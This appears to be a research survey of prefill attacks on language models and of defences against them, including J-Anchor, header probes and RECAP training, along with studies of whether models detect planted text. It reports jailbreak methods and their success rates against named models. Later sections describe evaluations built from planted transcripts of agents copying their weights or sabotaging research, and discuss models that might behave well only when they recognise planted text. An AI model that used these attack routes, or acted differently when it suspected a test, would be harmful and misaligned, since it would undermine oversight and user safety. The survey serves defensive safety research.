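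2. It takes the higher of the two scores in each of three selected layers and averages them. If the average is 0.75 or less, J-Anchor stays off for the whole request.
3. Otherwise it sets a target for refusal in each layer it will correct.
4. At every planted token, it measures the current refusal score and adds whatever is missing to reach the target.
5. While the model generates the rest, it repeats the correction whenever refusal falls below its original level at the header.

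Refusal has several directions in each layer, and each direction has its own target. If z is a score at the header, the target is:

target = ρ × max(z_refusal, z_harm)

The strength ρ is 2 or 3, depending on the model, so the target is at least twice the header's refusal score whenever that score is positive. The correction therefore goes well beyond what the model had lost, although J-Anchor is usually described as restoring lost refusal.

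The harm score in the formula raises the target when the model registered harm but had only a weak tendency to refuse. Without it, 500-token prefills succeeded on 9% to 24% of requests with Qwen3.5-4B, compared with at most 1% for the full method.

J-Anchor cut attack success from 54–89% to at most 5% across four models when the planted openings were short and fixed. With 500-token openings, it cut success from 82–94% to at most 2.5% on three of the models and to 11.5% on Qwen3-8B.

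The direction of the correction seems to matter on most models. On three models, 53% to 81% of the long prefills still succeeded after corrections along random directions. On Gemma 4, however, random corrections worked almost as well as J-Anchor (0.3% of attacks succeeded). Since almost any disturbance stopped the attack on that model, the result is weak evidence that lost refusal was the problem.

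With J-Anchor, over-refusal on XSTest stayed at 7.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, hardly changed for Qwen3.5-4B, and rose from 12% to 16% for Gemma 4. On OKTest, a similar set of requests, it rose from 12% to 17% for Qwen3.5-4B. Step 2 leaves apparently harmless requests alone, which protects the model's abilities. Without this step, Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 87% to 43%.

### The two defences compared

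*J-Anchor* also tested Any-Depth Alignment, using 500-token openings written by an abliterated Gemma 3 model instead of the fine-tuned GPT. This helps check whether the header probe recognises only one model's writing style. The table shows the results, scored by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for StrongREJECT requests, harmless XSTest requests and 100 mathematics problems.

| Model | Defence | Attack success | XSTest refused | MATH-500 correct |
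|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 99.4% | 6.8% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Header probe | 0.3% | 6.8% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | J-Anchor | 0.3% | 7.2% | 51% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 99.4% | 2.8% | 87% |
| Qwen3-8B | Header probe | 0.0% | 3.2% | 86% |
| Qwen3-8B | J-Anchor | 4.5% | 5.2% | 86% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | None | 98.7% | 4.4% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Header probe | 1.9% | 4.8% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | J-Anchor | 1.0% | 6.8% | 90% |
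| Gemma 4 E4B | None | 99.0% | 9.2% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Header probe | 11.2% | 12.8% | 87% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | J-Anchor | 0.3% | 15.6% | 91% |

The header probe mostly holds up against the new openings, but it has to be trained separately for each model. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, for which its developers had released probes, it does as well as J-Anchor or better. The J-Anchor researchers trained the probes for the other two models themselves, and those probes let more attacks through and wrongly stopped more mathematics answers.

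J-Anchor's apparent advantage on over-refusal in the main results is not reliable, because it depends on the judge. By the paper's main judge, WildGuard, Qwen3.5-4B refused 41% of XSTest requests with the header probe and 6% with J-Anchor. By DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it refused 5% and 7%. The judges may differ because the probe stops some answers partway, and WildGuard counts these as refusals while DeepSeek-V4-Flash counts them as attempts to help. By DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the probe over-refuses slightly less than J-Anchor in seven of eight comparisons across XSTest and OKTest.

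### Probes alongside external classifiers

External classifiers can also catch most harmful planted text, as the Gemma-2-9B results show. Their main disadvantage is the extra time and memory they need. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a classifier needs nearly half a second and over 900 megabytes of extra memory to check a 10,000-token reply. The header probe needs about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes whatever the length, because the model has already processed the reply. This makes it practical to check a reply repeatedly while the user reads it, although the user may still see some harmful words before a check stops the rest.

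*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) makes the same argument for using probes to monitor for misuse: they reuse activations the model has already computed, instead of passing the full output through a second language model.

A host can use a probe and an external classifier together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combined a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with a small external classifier. On conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the combination was more robust than the small classifier alone and cost about a hundredth as much to run, with both set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. It was more robust partly because the mistakes of a probe and a classifier tend to overlap less than those of two external classifiers. The test covered jailbreaks in general, so it does not show how much the combination would help against prefills.

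### Who can use these defences

All these methods depend on the program that runs the model, so they suit a company that hosts it. Developers who build on another company's model usually cannot read its activations, so they cannot use the header probe or J-Anchor. They may still be able to use the version of Any-Depth Alignment that lets the model reconsider, if the service lets them continue a partial reply.

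Someone who runs an open-weight model can leave the defence out, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They compare this to switching off an external classifier. That person can also use abliteration instead of a prefill. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that abliteration works on 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters.

The defences are thus available mainly to hosts. Hosts could also just reject prefills, but the defences are useful to those that want to keep prefills for legitimate developers. They can also help against attacks that need no prefill. The header probe cut the success rate of four kinds of prompt attack on Gemma-2-9B from over 50% to about 2%. Neither defence requires the model to recognise that someone else wrote the opening.

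J-Anchor gives less protection against attacks that disguise the request, because whether it switches on depends on how harmful the request looks. PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request, still succeeded 21% of the time on Qwen3.5-4B with J-Anchor and no prefill, compared with 58% for the undefended model.

In another test, an attacking model led the conversation towards the harmful request over up to ten turns, and a 500-token opening followed. J-Anchor switched on in 84 of 100 conversations, and only one of those ended in a harmful answer. It never switched on in the other 16, and 13 of those ended in a harmful answer. The attacker in this test could adapt to the defended model's replies, whereas PAIR's rewritten requests were optimised against the undefended model. An attacker who set out to keep J-Anchor switched off would probably succeed more often.

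## Planted reasoning, and reinforcement learning against it

A reasoning model writes its reasoning in a separate block, called the reasoning channel, before it answers. If someone plants the opening of the answer, the model can depart from it only in the rest of the answer. Planted reasoning gives the model more chances to do so, because it can question the planted text in the reasoning that follows and again when it starts the answer.

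An attacker can also stop the model from adding its own reasoning by closing the reasoning block right after the planted text or by leaving the block empty. The effect of planted reasoning therefore depends heavily on what the model can still write before it answers.

### Planted reasoning with and without a planted answer

Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026), in *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, tested planted reasoning and planted answer openings, separately and together, on three hosted models. They sent each model 100 harmful requests from AdvBench in six ways, for 1,800 cases in total. The answer had no planted opening, a stock opening ("Sure, I would love to help with that, here is"), or an opening that named the request, and they tried each of these with and without planted reasoning.

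An uncensored model, Wizard-Vicuna-30B, wrote the reasoning as a first-person plan for carrying out the request. Every plan ended with a sentence saying it was time to begin, meant to discourage further reasoning. DeepSeek's interface has a field for supplying reasoning, but the other two don't, so the researchers put an imitation reasoning block at the start of the answer. Google's own interface for Gemini 3 rejects prefills, but its second interface, for programs written for OpenAI's models, accepted them.

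The table shows attack success rates.

| Planted text | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Reasoning only | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Stock opening | 78% | 19% | 1% |
| Stock opening and reasoning | 99% | 65% | 1% |
| Opening that names the request | 83% | 56% | 1% |
| Opening that names the request, and reasoning | 97% | 76% | 0% |

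Planted reasoning had no effect by itself, but when combined with a planted opening to the answer, it raised the success rate on Gemini and DeepSeek by 14 to 46 percentage points.

Brůna and colleagues think this depends on where the planted text stops. Almost anything, including a refusal, can follow a plan that ends with a complete sentence, while very few refusals continue from "here is". But they did not measure the next-token probabilities. Planting an opening in the answer also ends the model's chance to reason further, which could produce the same pattern. Breaking off the planted reasoning mid-sentence, without planting an opening in the answer, would help separate the two explanations.

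Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted all six versions, although in up to 8% of cases it gave a partly harmful answer before stopping. The researchers suggest that it may recognise planted text, but they did not test this. They also suggest that DeepSeek resisted answer openings better than Gemini because it could correct itself in its reasoning. This is hard to tell because the two models differ in many other ways.

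DeepSeek V4 Flash was also the judge, so it scored its own replies. One of the researchers scored 100 of those replies by hand, and their scores matched the model's on 92.

### Harmful reasoning followed by a refusal

The near-zero rates for planted reasoning seem to conflict with the high rates Struppek and colleagues found when they planted openings in the reasoning of open-weight models. Much of the difference probably comes from scoring, because they counted harmful reasoning as a success even if the model then refused in its answer. So the open-weight models often did recover, but only after writing harmful reasoning that anyone running the model can read.

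They also tried to skip the reasoning by planting the marker that ends it, followed by an opening for the answer. With Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, this sometimes worked better than planting text in the reasoning, though the answers were often less detailed. The newer Qwen3-2507 and Qwen3-Next models largely ignored the marker and reasoned anyway.

GPT-OSS-120B resisted openings planted in its reasoning far better than openings planted in its answer after empty reasoning, so much of its safety seems to depend on its reasoning. When it resisted, it usually explained briefly why the request was not allowed and then refused. Removing the reasoning channel altogether also worked well for the attacker, but generally produced less detailed answers than leaving the channel empty.

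The reasoning channel protects GPT-OSS only if the model does its own checking there. The tailored opening that imitated a safety assessment replaced that check with a false one. Harmful answers averaged 2,912 tokens with this opening, compared with 1,754 for the strategies that left the reasoning empty.

### A mistake in the model's own turn

Planted mistakes are a simpler case than harmful requests, because the model has no conflict between helping and refusing. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave 14 open models the same mistake in two different places. None of them used a reasoning stage. In one version, the assistant's reply already states that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model continues from there. In the other, the user's message contains the wrong answer, and the model starts a new reply. The measure is:

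blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the mistake in the model's turn / accuracy with the mistake in the user's turn)

For example, if a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the mistake is in the user's message and 20% of the time when it is in its own reply, its blind spot is 75%. The average blind spot across the 14 models was 64.5%. The mistakes included trivial slips, errors that GPT-4.1 inserted into school mathematics solutions, and real errors from other models' solutions. Lack of knowledge can't explain the gap, since the models corrected the same mistakes in the user's message.

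As Tsui acknowledges, the test changes both whose turn contains the mistake and whether the model starts a new turn after it. Any-Depth Alignment restores refusals just by inserting a new assistant header, so part of the gap may come from the new turn.

Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89%. It raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 57% to 90%, about the same as its reasoning counterpart, R1. "Wait" is itself planted text, and the model continues it with what usually comes next, a correction.

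Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In five common datasets for training chat models, the median example contains no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two datasets of text written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 and 170 such words, respectively. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning datasets reduced its blind spot on mathematics by 76%, even though over 98% of the examples were not mathematical. Models trained to reason had a small blind spot or none.

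The 64.5% figure applies to planted mistakes and does not estimate how often models miss their own. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and not corrected, and put them in the user's message, where the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. The models may not have known how to fix some of the rest.

### Irrelevant and mistaken thoughts

Reasoning models can still go badly wrong if the planted text sends them off in another direction. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, planted four kinds of text at the start of the reasoning and left the block open:

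- rambling with no content
- reasoning about an unrelated question
- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question
- a flawed solution to the right question

The researchers used questions in mathematics, science and coding, and mainly tested models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. When asked about an irrelevant thought, the larger models nearly always recognised that it did not address the question. But when the researchers planted the same thought in the models' own reasoning, they often continued it. In the worst case, planted text cut accuracy to 8% of its original value.

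Larger models did worse than smaller ones when the irrelevant thought was short. The researchers read 30 failures of the 70-billion-parameter model, and in 28 of them it had continued in the style of the planted thought. In 29 it checked its work at least once, but only the individual steps, not whether it was solving the right problem.

They also read 30 successes. The model noticed the wrong question during its reasoning in 16 of them, recovered only in the answer in 9, and got the answer right by chance in 5. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that models often answer correctly even after a planted error has corrupted their reasoning. Models can therefore recover at the answer stage in mathematics as well as with harmful requests.

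Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped most after flawed solutions and full-length reasoning about an altered question, but even then accuracy reached at most about half its normal level.

Yang and colleagues turned the same weakness into an attack. The user asks a harmless question, and the attacker plants a harmful one in the model's reasoning, with a few words that encourage an answer. In all three model families they tested, the smallest model resisted best. Among the models trained on R1's output, the trend reversed when the attack was in the user's message, so resistance to one attack did not carry over to the other. An attacker could also get such text to a model without any prefill, because some models search the web or run code while they reason.

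In a later study, *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) got a much more favourable result. They took reasoning that nine open models had written for problems they could solve. In most tests, they altered one step and let the same model continue. The alterations included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the start of reasoning about another topic. They made each alteration at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and generated eight continuations. For most models, the majority of continuations reached the right answer on nearly every problem, and larger models generally did better.

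The two studies' results probably differ because of what comes before the planted text. In the first study, the planted text opens the reasoning, so the model has no work of its own to return to, whereas in the second it usually follows some of the model's own correct reasoning. Alterations near the beginning did more damage, which fits this explanation. The second study also used only problems that every model could solve.

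Recovery in the second study often began with an expression of doubt. About 15% of sentences in normal reasoning expressed doubt. The share jumped after an alteration, then returned to normal within about five sentences.

A model can follow the style of planted reasoning as well as its claims. Of the changes von Recum and colleagues made to a model's partial reasoning, the most damaging overall was a paraphrase by another model, which introduced no mistakes but removed many expressions of doubt. The original model then continued in the same confident style, with doubt in only about 8% of sentences, and reached the right answer less often.

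Recovery can also be expensive. A paragraph from Wikipedia made the reasoning between 53% and 665% longer, depending on the model.

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested 13 models and found that planted arithmetic errors reduced accuracy by 50% to 60% in small models, but far less in large ones. Unnecessary extra steps reduced accuracy by at most 6%, even in the smallest models.

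### Reinforcement learning from planted mistakes

Reinforcement learning can give a model practice in recovering, but only if the model sometimes fails. The model generates several replies to a question, and training makes the better ones more likely. If all the replies are correct, none is better than the others, so there is nothing to reinforce. When a reply scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the strength of the training signal is roughly proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 if the model succeeds half the time but only about 0.1 if it succeeds 99% of the time.

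Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, used planted mistakes to restore the training signal. They chose mathematics questions that a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered correctly in 121 to 127 of 128 tries. For each question, they took one of the model's wrong attempts and planted the beginning of it, up to a point from which the model would still succeed about half the time.

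This training raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 40.6% to 44.5%, while ordinary training on the same questions raised it only to 40.7%. The trained model recovered better from misleading reasoning, but correct planted reasoning helped it somewhat less than before. Training a model to override planted mistakes may therefore also make it less likely to continue correct reasoning.

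### What 200 words of another model's reasoning can do

Safety training has the same shortage of failures once a model refuses almost every harmful request. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* by planting harmful reasoning during reinforcement learning.

They first tested how far a model's safety depends on the start of its reasoning. They had other models continue from the first 200 words of reasoning by a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the least safe of five trained on R1's output. They then did the same with reasoning from the safest of the five, which has 32 billion parameters. The table shows the share of final answers to the StrongREJECT requests that GPT-4o judged safe.

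| Model | Nothing planted | Reasoning from the 1.5B model | Reasoning from the 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 14% | 13% | 51% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 36% | 21% | 64% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 58% | 45% | 71% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 68% | 48% | 69% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 72% | 35% | 74% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 95% | 77% | 84% |

Each model's safety tended to move towards that of the model that wrote the planted reasoning. Even the 32B model's reasoning made Qwen3-4B-Thinking less safe, because the 4B model was safer to begin with.

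Planted reasoning alone changed the final answers here, but it had no effect on the three hosted models. The R1-Distill models' weaker safety training probably explains part of the difference. The planted text here also stops after 200 words, presumably often mid-thought, while the plans in the other study ended with a complete sentence.

### Training against the planted direction

Peng and colleagues call their training method RECAP, short for Robust Safety Alignment via Counter-Aligned Prefilling. It plants reasoning that points in the wrong direction for each kind of request:

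- For a harmful request, it plants unsafe reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model with weak safety training writes five versions, and the researchers keep one that Llama Guard labels unsafe, or the least safe one if it labels none of them unsafe.
- For a harmless request, it plants over-cautious reasoning. The researchers obtain this by fine-tuning the same model on safety examples until it refuses too much.

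One of their examples is a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. The planted reasoning calls the question unsafe and recommends a refusal, so the model has to override it to give a useful answer. Since the training includes both kinds of request, a model can't earn high rewards by always refusing after planted text and has to judge each request instead.

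The full training set had 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that a model might wrongly refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. The researchers planted 500 words in half of the harmful and harmless requests and none in the mathematics problems.

For each request, the model generated 16 replies. Other models scored the final answers for safety or helpfulness, and the reasoning earned no reward of its own. Training then calculated an advantage for each reply:

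advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16 replies) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 replies recover and receive a reward of 1, while the other 12 follow the unsafe reasoning and receive 0. (The real safety reward is a continuous score.) The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the advantage is about +1.7 for a recovery and −0.6 for a failure. Training makes the tokens in the four recoveries more likely and those in the failures less likely.

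The gradients cover only the tokens after the planted part. The planted words are the same in all 16 replies, so they can't explain why some replies did better than others, and the model doesn't need to learn to write them.

The algorithm, DAPO, discards a request if all 16 replies do well or all fail. Planted reasoning therefore helps keep a harmful request in training even when the model would normally refuse it every time.

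### Gains over the same training without planting

The researchers used the 8B and 14B models from the earlier test to compare RECAP with DAPO, which was run on the same data without planted reasoning. In the table, WildJailbreak and Fortress are sets of requests that disguise a harmful purpose.

| Test | 8B, no planting | 8B, RECAP | 14B, no planting | 14B, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, safe | 96.81% | 99.68% | 99.04% | 99.04% |
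| StrongREJECT with planted reasoning, safe | 79.23% | 98.70% | 80.51% | 98.08% |
| WildJailbreak, safe | 72.90% | 88.75% | 77.60% | 91.65% |
| Fortress, safe | 68.86% | 86.84% | 67.85% | 80.17% |
| XSTest, helpful | 78.00% | 91.87% | 96.80% | 96.80% |
| MATH-500, correct | 82.20% | 83.60% | 88.80% | 90.00% |

On the 8B model, the rise from 79.23% to 98.70% means unsafe answers fell from about 65 to 4 out of 313. Ordinary reinforcement learning had already produced much of the total improvement, raising the score from the untrained model's 45.05% to 79.23%.

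RECAP also helped on disguised requests with no planted text, so the model had learned more than how to respond to a prefill. In the test with planted reasoning, the model sometimes began to reconsider well after the planted text ended. Of its first signs of reconsidering, 31% came in the first quarter of the reasoning it generated and 12% came in the last quarter.

The result doesn't seem to depend on using GPT-4o as the judge. Three people scored 250 answers to StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak requests and rated 93% of RECAP's answers safe, compared with 82% for ordinary training. The planted reasoning in the main test came from the same model family as the reasoning used in training, but training Qwen3-4B on reasoning written by a small Llama model worked just as well.

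Peng and colleagues also compared RECAP with the reset-token method, which teaches a model to discard a bad reply and start again. On the 8B model, that method scored 67.51% on StrongREJECT with planted reasoning, below even ordinary reinforcement learning. It used supervised training and direct preference optimisation rather than reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show whether the reset token itself caused the lower score.

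### How much to plant, and from which source

The researchers then varied the share of harmful requests with planted reasoning and the length of that reasoning. These tests used the 8B model, with no mathematics problems and no reasoning planted in harmless requests.

| Planted in training | StrongREJECT with planted reasoning, safe | WildJailbreak, safe | XSTest, helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.5% | 69.2% | 90.4% |
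| 25% of harmful requests | 95.2% | 67.2% | 96.0% |
| 50% | 96.5% | 79.3% | 92.0% |
| 75% | 96.8% | 85.8% | 91.2% |
| 100% | 97.4% | 80.4% | 89.8% |
| 100 words | 93.0% | 73.9% | 92.4% |
| 300 words | 96.8% | 79.5% | 92.0% |
| 500 words | 98.4% | 83.7% | 91.2% |
| 700 words | 97.1% | 80.6% | 86.8% |

Planting reasoning in a larger share of requests kept improving the model's resistance to it, but safety on WildJailbreak peaked at a share of 75%. If every harmful request comes with planted reasoning, the model never practises starting its own reasoning. The researchers chose 50% as a compromise between safety and helpfulness.

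Lengthening the planted text also helped, up to 500 words, probably because it gave the model more to overcome. At 700 words, WildJailbreak safety and helpfulness both fell, and the researchers suspect the model had begun to rely on the planted text.

The source of the reasoning mattered most. In a separate comparison, the researchers planted either unsafe reasoning or safe reasoning taken from STAR-1, a dataset of careful responses to harmful requests.

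| Planted in training | StrongREJECT, safe | StrongREJECT with planted reasoning, safe | WildJailbreak, safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reasoning | 98.1% | 96.8% | 89.5% |
| Nothing | 97.4% | 82.4% | 63.4% |
| Safe reasoning | 71.9% | 57.8% | 33.9% |

Planting safe reasoning made the model much less safe than planting nothing, probably because the model can earn a high reward just by continuing the planted text, so it gets no practice in correcting unsafe reasoning. It doesn't learn to write the safe reasoning either, because the gradients leave out the planted words. If all 16 replies are safe, DAPO discards the request and the model learns nothing from it. At test time, without a planted beginning, the model has to write its own, and training has hardly improved its ability to write a safe one.

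Safe reasoning is more useful as training text for the model to imitate. Supervised fine-tuning on STAR-1, which trains the model to write such reasoning, raised the same model's safety on WildJailbreak from 24.4% to 75.5%.

### Repeated resets and full replacement

Peng and colleagues also tried two stronger attacks on StrongREJECT requests. In the first, the attacker replaces all of the reasoning with unsafe text and closes the block, so the model must answer immediately. The 8B model gave safe answers to 98% of requests after RECAP, compared with 70% after ordinary reinforcement learning. For the 14B model, the figures were 96% and 73%. These models could therefore recover in the answer without further reasoning.

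The repeated-reset attack tests whether a recovery lasts. The attacker plants unsafe reasoning and lets the model finish its reply, then adds a sentence telling the model to ignore the discussion so far and start again. The attacker plants the same or slightly altered reasoning after that sentence and lets the model continue. The table shows the share of safe answers after one, two and three rounds.

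| Training | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planting | 79.23% | 70.29% | 69.65% |
| RECAP | 98.72% | 98.08% | 97.44% |

RECAP lost little over three rounds, but the attack was not especially demanding, because it repeated much the same text and did not search for wording that would work against the trained model. Neither attack planted the first words of the answer along with the reasoning, the combination that raised the success rate on Gemini from 1% to 99%. RECAP trains a model to override planted reasoning, but these tests don't show whether that training would be enough if the answer also began with "Sure, here is".

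## Planted earlier turns, and whether models recognise text they did not write

Training on planted reasoning can teach a model to abandon a harmful or mistaken line of reasoning without teaching it to detect that the reasoning came from someone else. Detection means identifying text in the assistant's turns that came from another source. Resistance, or override, means turning away from the direction of that text, whether or not the model has detected its source.

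Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They use "prefill awareness" to mean a model's ability to distinguish its own past output from output that someone has inserted or edited.

### A test with harmless preferences

Harmful text is a poor test of whether a model can detect planted text. A model that breaks off a planted harmful answer may have recognised that it did not write it, or it may refuse harmful content whoever wrote it. Wang and colleagues therefore used harmless questions, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games.

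GPT-5 wrote 3,000 such questions, and 1,527 remained after the researchers removed duplicates. They put each question to each model in seven wordings and, for each model, kept only the questions on which it chose the same option every time. That left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5. These stable preferences let the researchers see whether a model returns to its original choice after reading a planted argument for the other option.

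They planted the argument in one of three places:

- in the reasoning, as an unfinished passage that leans towards an option
- at the start of the answer, as an opening sentence that breaks off partway
- in an earlier turn, as a complete reply, after which the user asks for one final answer

In the main test, the tested model had written the planted text itself after being told to argue for a particular option. The text was still off-policy, because the model would not have written it if asked only the question.

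After the model had continued, GPT-5 judged whether its final position departed from the planted one. The researchers then asked the model whether any of its earlier text had been inserted, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. They asked the same question about replies that nobody had altered. The score is:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of planted text flagged + share of unaltered text accepted)

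A model that always says it wrote the text scores 50%. Opus 4.5 scored 67.6% when the planted text was in its reasoning and went against its preference. It never flagged unaltered text, so it must have flagged about 35% of the planted passages. It resisted 48.6% of them.

The two abilities often came apart. The table shows how often Opus 4.5 had one without the other.

| Where the text was planted | Flagged it but followed it | Resisted it without flagging it |
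|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

Across all eight models and conditions, the correlation between detection accuracy and resistance was only 0.08. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged far more passages than Opus 4.5, including 89% of those planted in its reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek V3 flagged almost nothing but sometimes resisted.

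The scores also depend on how the researchers run the test. When Opus 4.5 could reason before answering, its balanced accuracy on planted reasoning rose to 96%. When the question didn't mention prefill attacks, its accuracy fell. A warning at the start of the conversation raised its detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and its resistance by 17 to 45. But the warning also made the model depart from unaltered earlier turns more often, 12% of the time instead of 1%.

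### Style and preference

To find out what the models were reacting to, Wang and colleagues had other models rephrase the planted passages while keeping the arguments. They estimated how much a foreign style and a conflict with the model's preference each changed the odds of detection and of resistance. In the table, a value of 1 means no effect, and 2 means the odds doubled.

| Model | Detection, foreign style | Detection, conflict with preference | Resistance, foreign style | Resistance, conflict with preference |
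|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 16.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 13.5 |

In the Claude models, the style of planted text mainly affects whether the model detects it, while conflict with the model's preference mainly affects whether the model resists it. The pattern for resistance held in all eight models, but a foreign style made no difference to detection in Gemini 3 Flash.

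Other tests support this division between resistance and detection. Opus 4.5 resisted planted text more often on questions where its preference was more consistent, but it did not detect the text more often on those questions. When the researchers had it write the planted text in imitation of five of its normal replies, its detection rates fell from 34%, 35% and 9% in the three places to 6%, 0% and 0%, while its resistance fell much less.

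Extreme styles had the opposite effect. Opus 4.5 flagged 93% of passages in pirate dialect. Gemma 3 27B, which normally flagged almost nothing, flagged 96% of passages in a cutesy internet style full of "uwu". So a low detection rate can simply mean that the planted text sounded enough like the model's own writing.

Some of the detection in the main test may come from its set-up. Claude's planted reasoning appeared in the visible reply as an imitation reasoning block, as in Brůna and colleagues' test. In 97% of its explanations for flagging this reasoning, Opus 4.5 cited the unusual format, mostly the visible block. For planted answers, it usually cited a voice unlike its own. A model's explanation may not give the real cause of its answer, but these explanations are a reason not to assume that the 67.6% applies to hidden reasoning.

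Wang and colleagues also tried 331 higher-stakes questions about power-seeking, deception and everyday ethics. Opus 4.5 now resisted text planted in its reasoning 87% of the time, but its balanced accuracy fell to 53%, close to chance. When it resisted, it typically treated the planted position as its own mistake ("my previous answer was overthought") or objected that the question was leading, and it almost never suggested that someone else had written the text.

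### Judging authorship by the label

Style is also an unreliable guide to authorship. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) asked five commercial models whether they had written particular pieces of Python code. Balanced accuracy was between 49% and 58% for every combination of model and benchmark.

When the models had to pick their own solution from a pair, most tended to choose the longer one, so a model's accuracy against a given opponent correlated strongly (0.93) with how often its own solution was longer. Barkhordar and Thapa then removed comments and type annotations and renamed the variables. Ten of the twelve results they retested fell to around chance, although the code still carried enough signs of which model wrote it for a simple trained classifier to tell most of the pairs apart.

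The chat template's label on a planted earlier turn is a further cue. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, isolated this cue by placing the same message in an assistant turn, a user turn or a system message. In 13 of 25 open-weight models, the activations for the assistant version differed clearly from those for the other two. Seven of those 13 also tended to say they had written the assistant version. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 when the message was in the assistant turn and at most 0.07 elsewhere.

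This happened even when the model had not written the message. Li and colleagues then edited the activations in six of the models. When they replaced the part that marks a message as the assistant's with the values it has for a user's message, the models stopped claiming the message as their own. The reverse edit made them more likely to claim a user's message, by widely varying amounts.

The turn label can affect what a model does as well as what it says about authorship. In a number-guessing game, a message announced that its writer had chosen the secret number. Several models acted as the chooser if the message was in the assistant's turn, and as the guesser if it was in the user's. Editing the models' activations shifted these roles.

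This may help explain why an invented agreement in an earlier turn can influence a model. The planted turn carries the assistant label, and some models treat that label as evidence that they wrote the text. But 12 of the 25 models showed neither the internal mark nor the tendency to claim the message, so this can't explain every model's behaviour.

### Planted transcripts of misaligned actions

Safety evaluators use planted earlier turns to put a model in the middle of serious misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues used 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent does something its operators would not want, such as copying its own weights to another server or sabotaging research. They cut each transcript just before one of the later misaligned messages and let the model under test take the next step.

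Recent models usually did not continue the misbehaviour. GPT-5.2 avoided it in about 94% of transcripts, compared with 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Most models acknowledged in fewer than 10% of cases that the earlier actions were wrong. Opus 4.5 did so most often, in about 48%.

The researchers then asked each model whether it had produced the earlier messages. Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of the transcripts.

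That answer complicates the good results, because the test is meant to show what a model would do after it had begun to misbehave. If the model stops because it recognises that the earlier actions were not its own, it could still continue after taking such actions itself, and developers would then overestimate how safe it is. There is some basis for this concern. In Anthropic's tests, the older Claude Opus 4 generally continued an attempt to copy itself elsewhere once it believed it had started one.

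A model could also deliberately hide its misbehaviour by behaving well only in transcripts that it recognised as planted. The same problem affects AI control, a set of methods for safely using a model that may be working against its operators. Some of these methods edit or replace the model's output, and a model that detects the change gains information about the safeguards.

The 88% figure doesn't show that any of this happened. The researchers had no transcripts of egregious misbehaviour that Opus 4.5 had produced itself, so they couldn't measure how often it would wrongly disown its own actions. The model might answer "not me" because the actions were bad, whoever took them. The question also mentioned prefill attacks and came after the model had chosen its next step, so the model may not have considered that possibility until it was asked.

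### Successful work and hidden tags

For ordinary tasks, models can produce their own transcripts, which can serve as the missing control. Wang and colleagues collected transcripts of software repairs, harmless agent tasks and everyday chats from six models, and asked each model which ones were its own. With the basic wording of the question, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on the software repairs but only 52% on the chats. GPT-5.2 did better on the chats, with 74%, than on the software repairs, with 41%.

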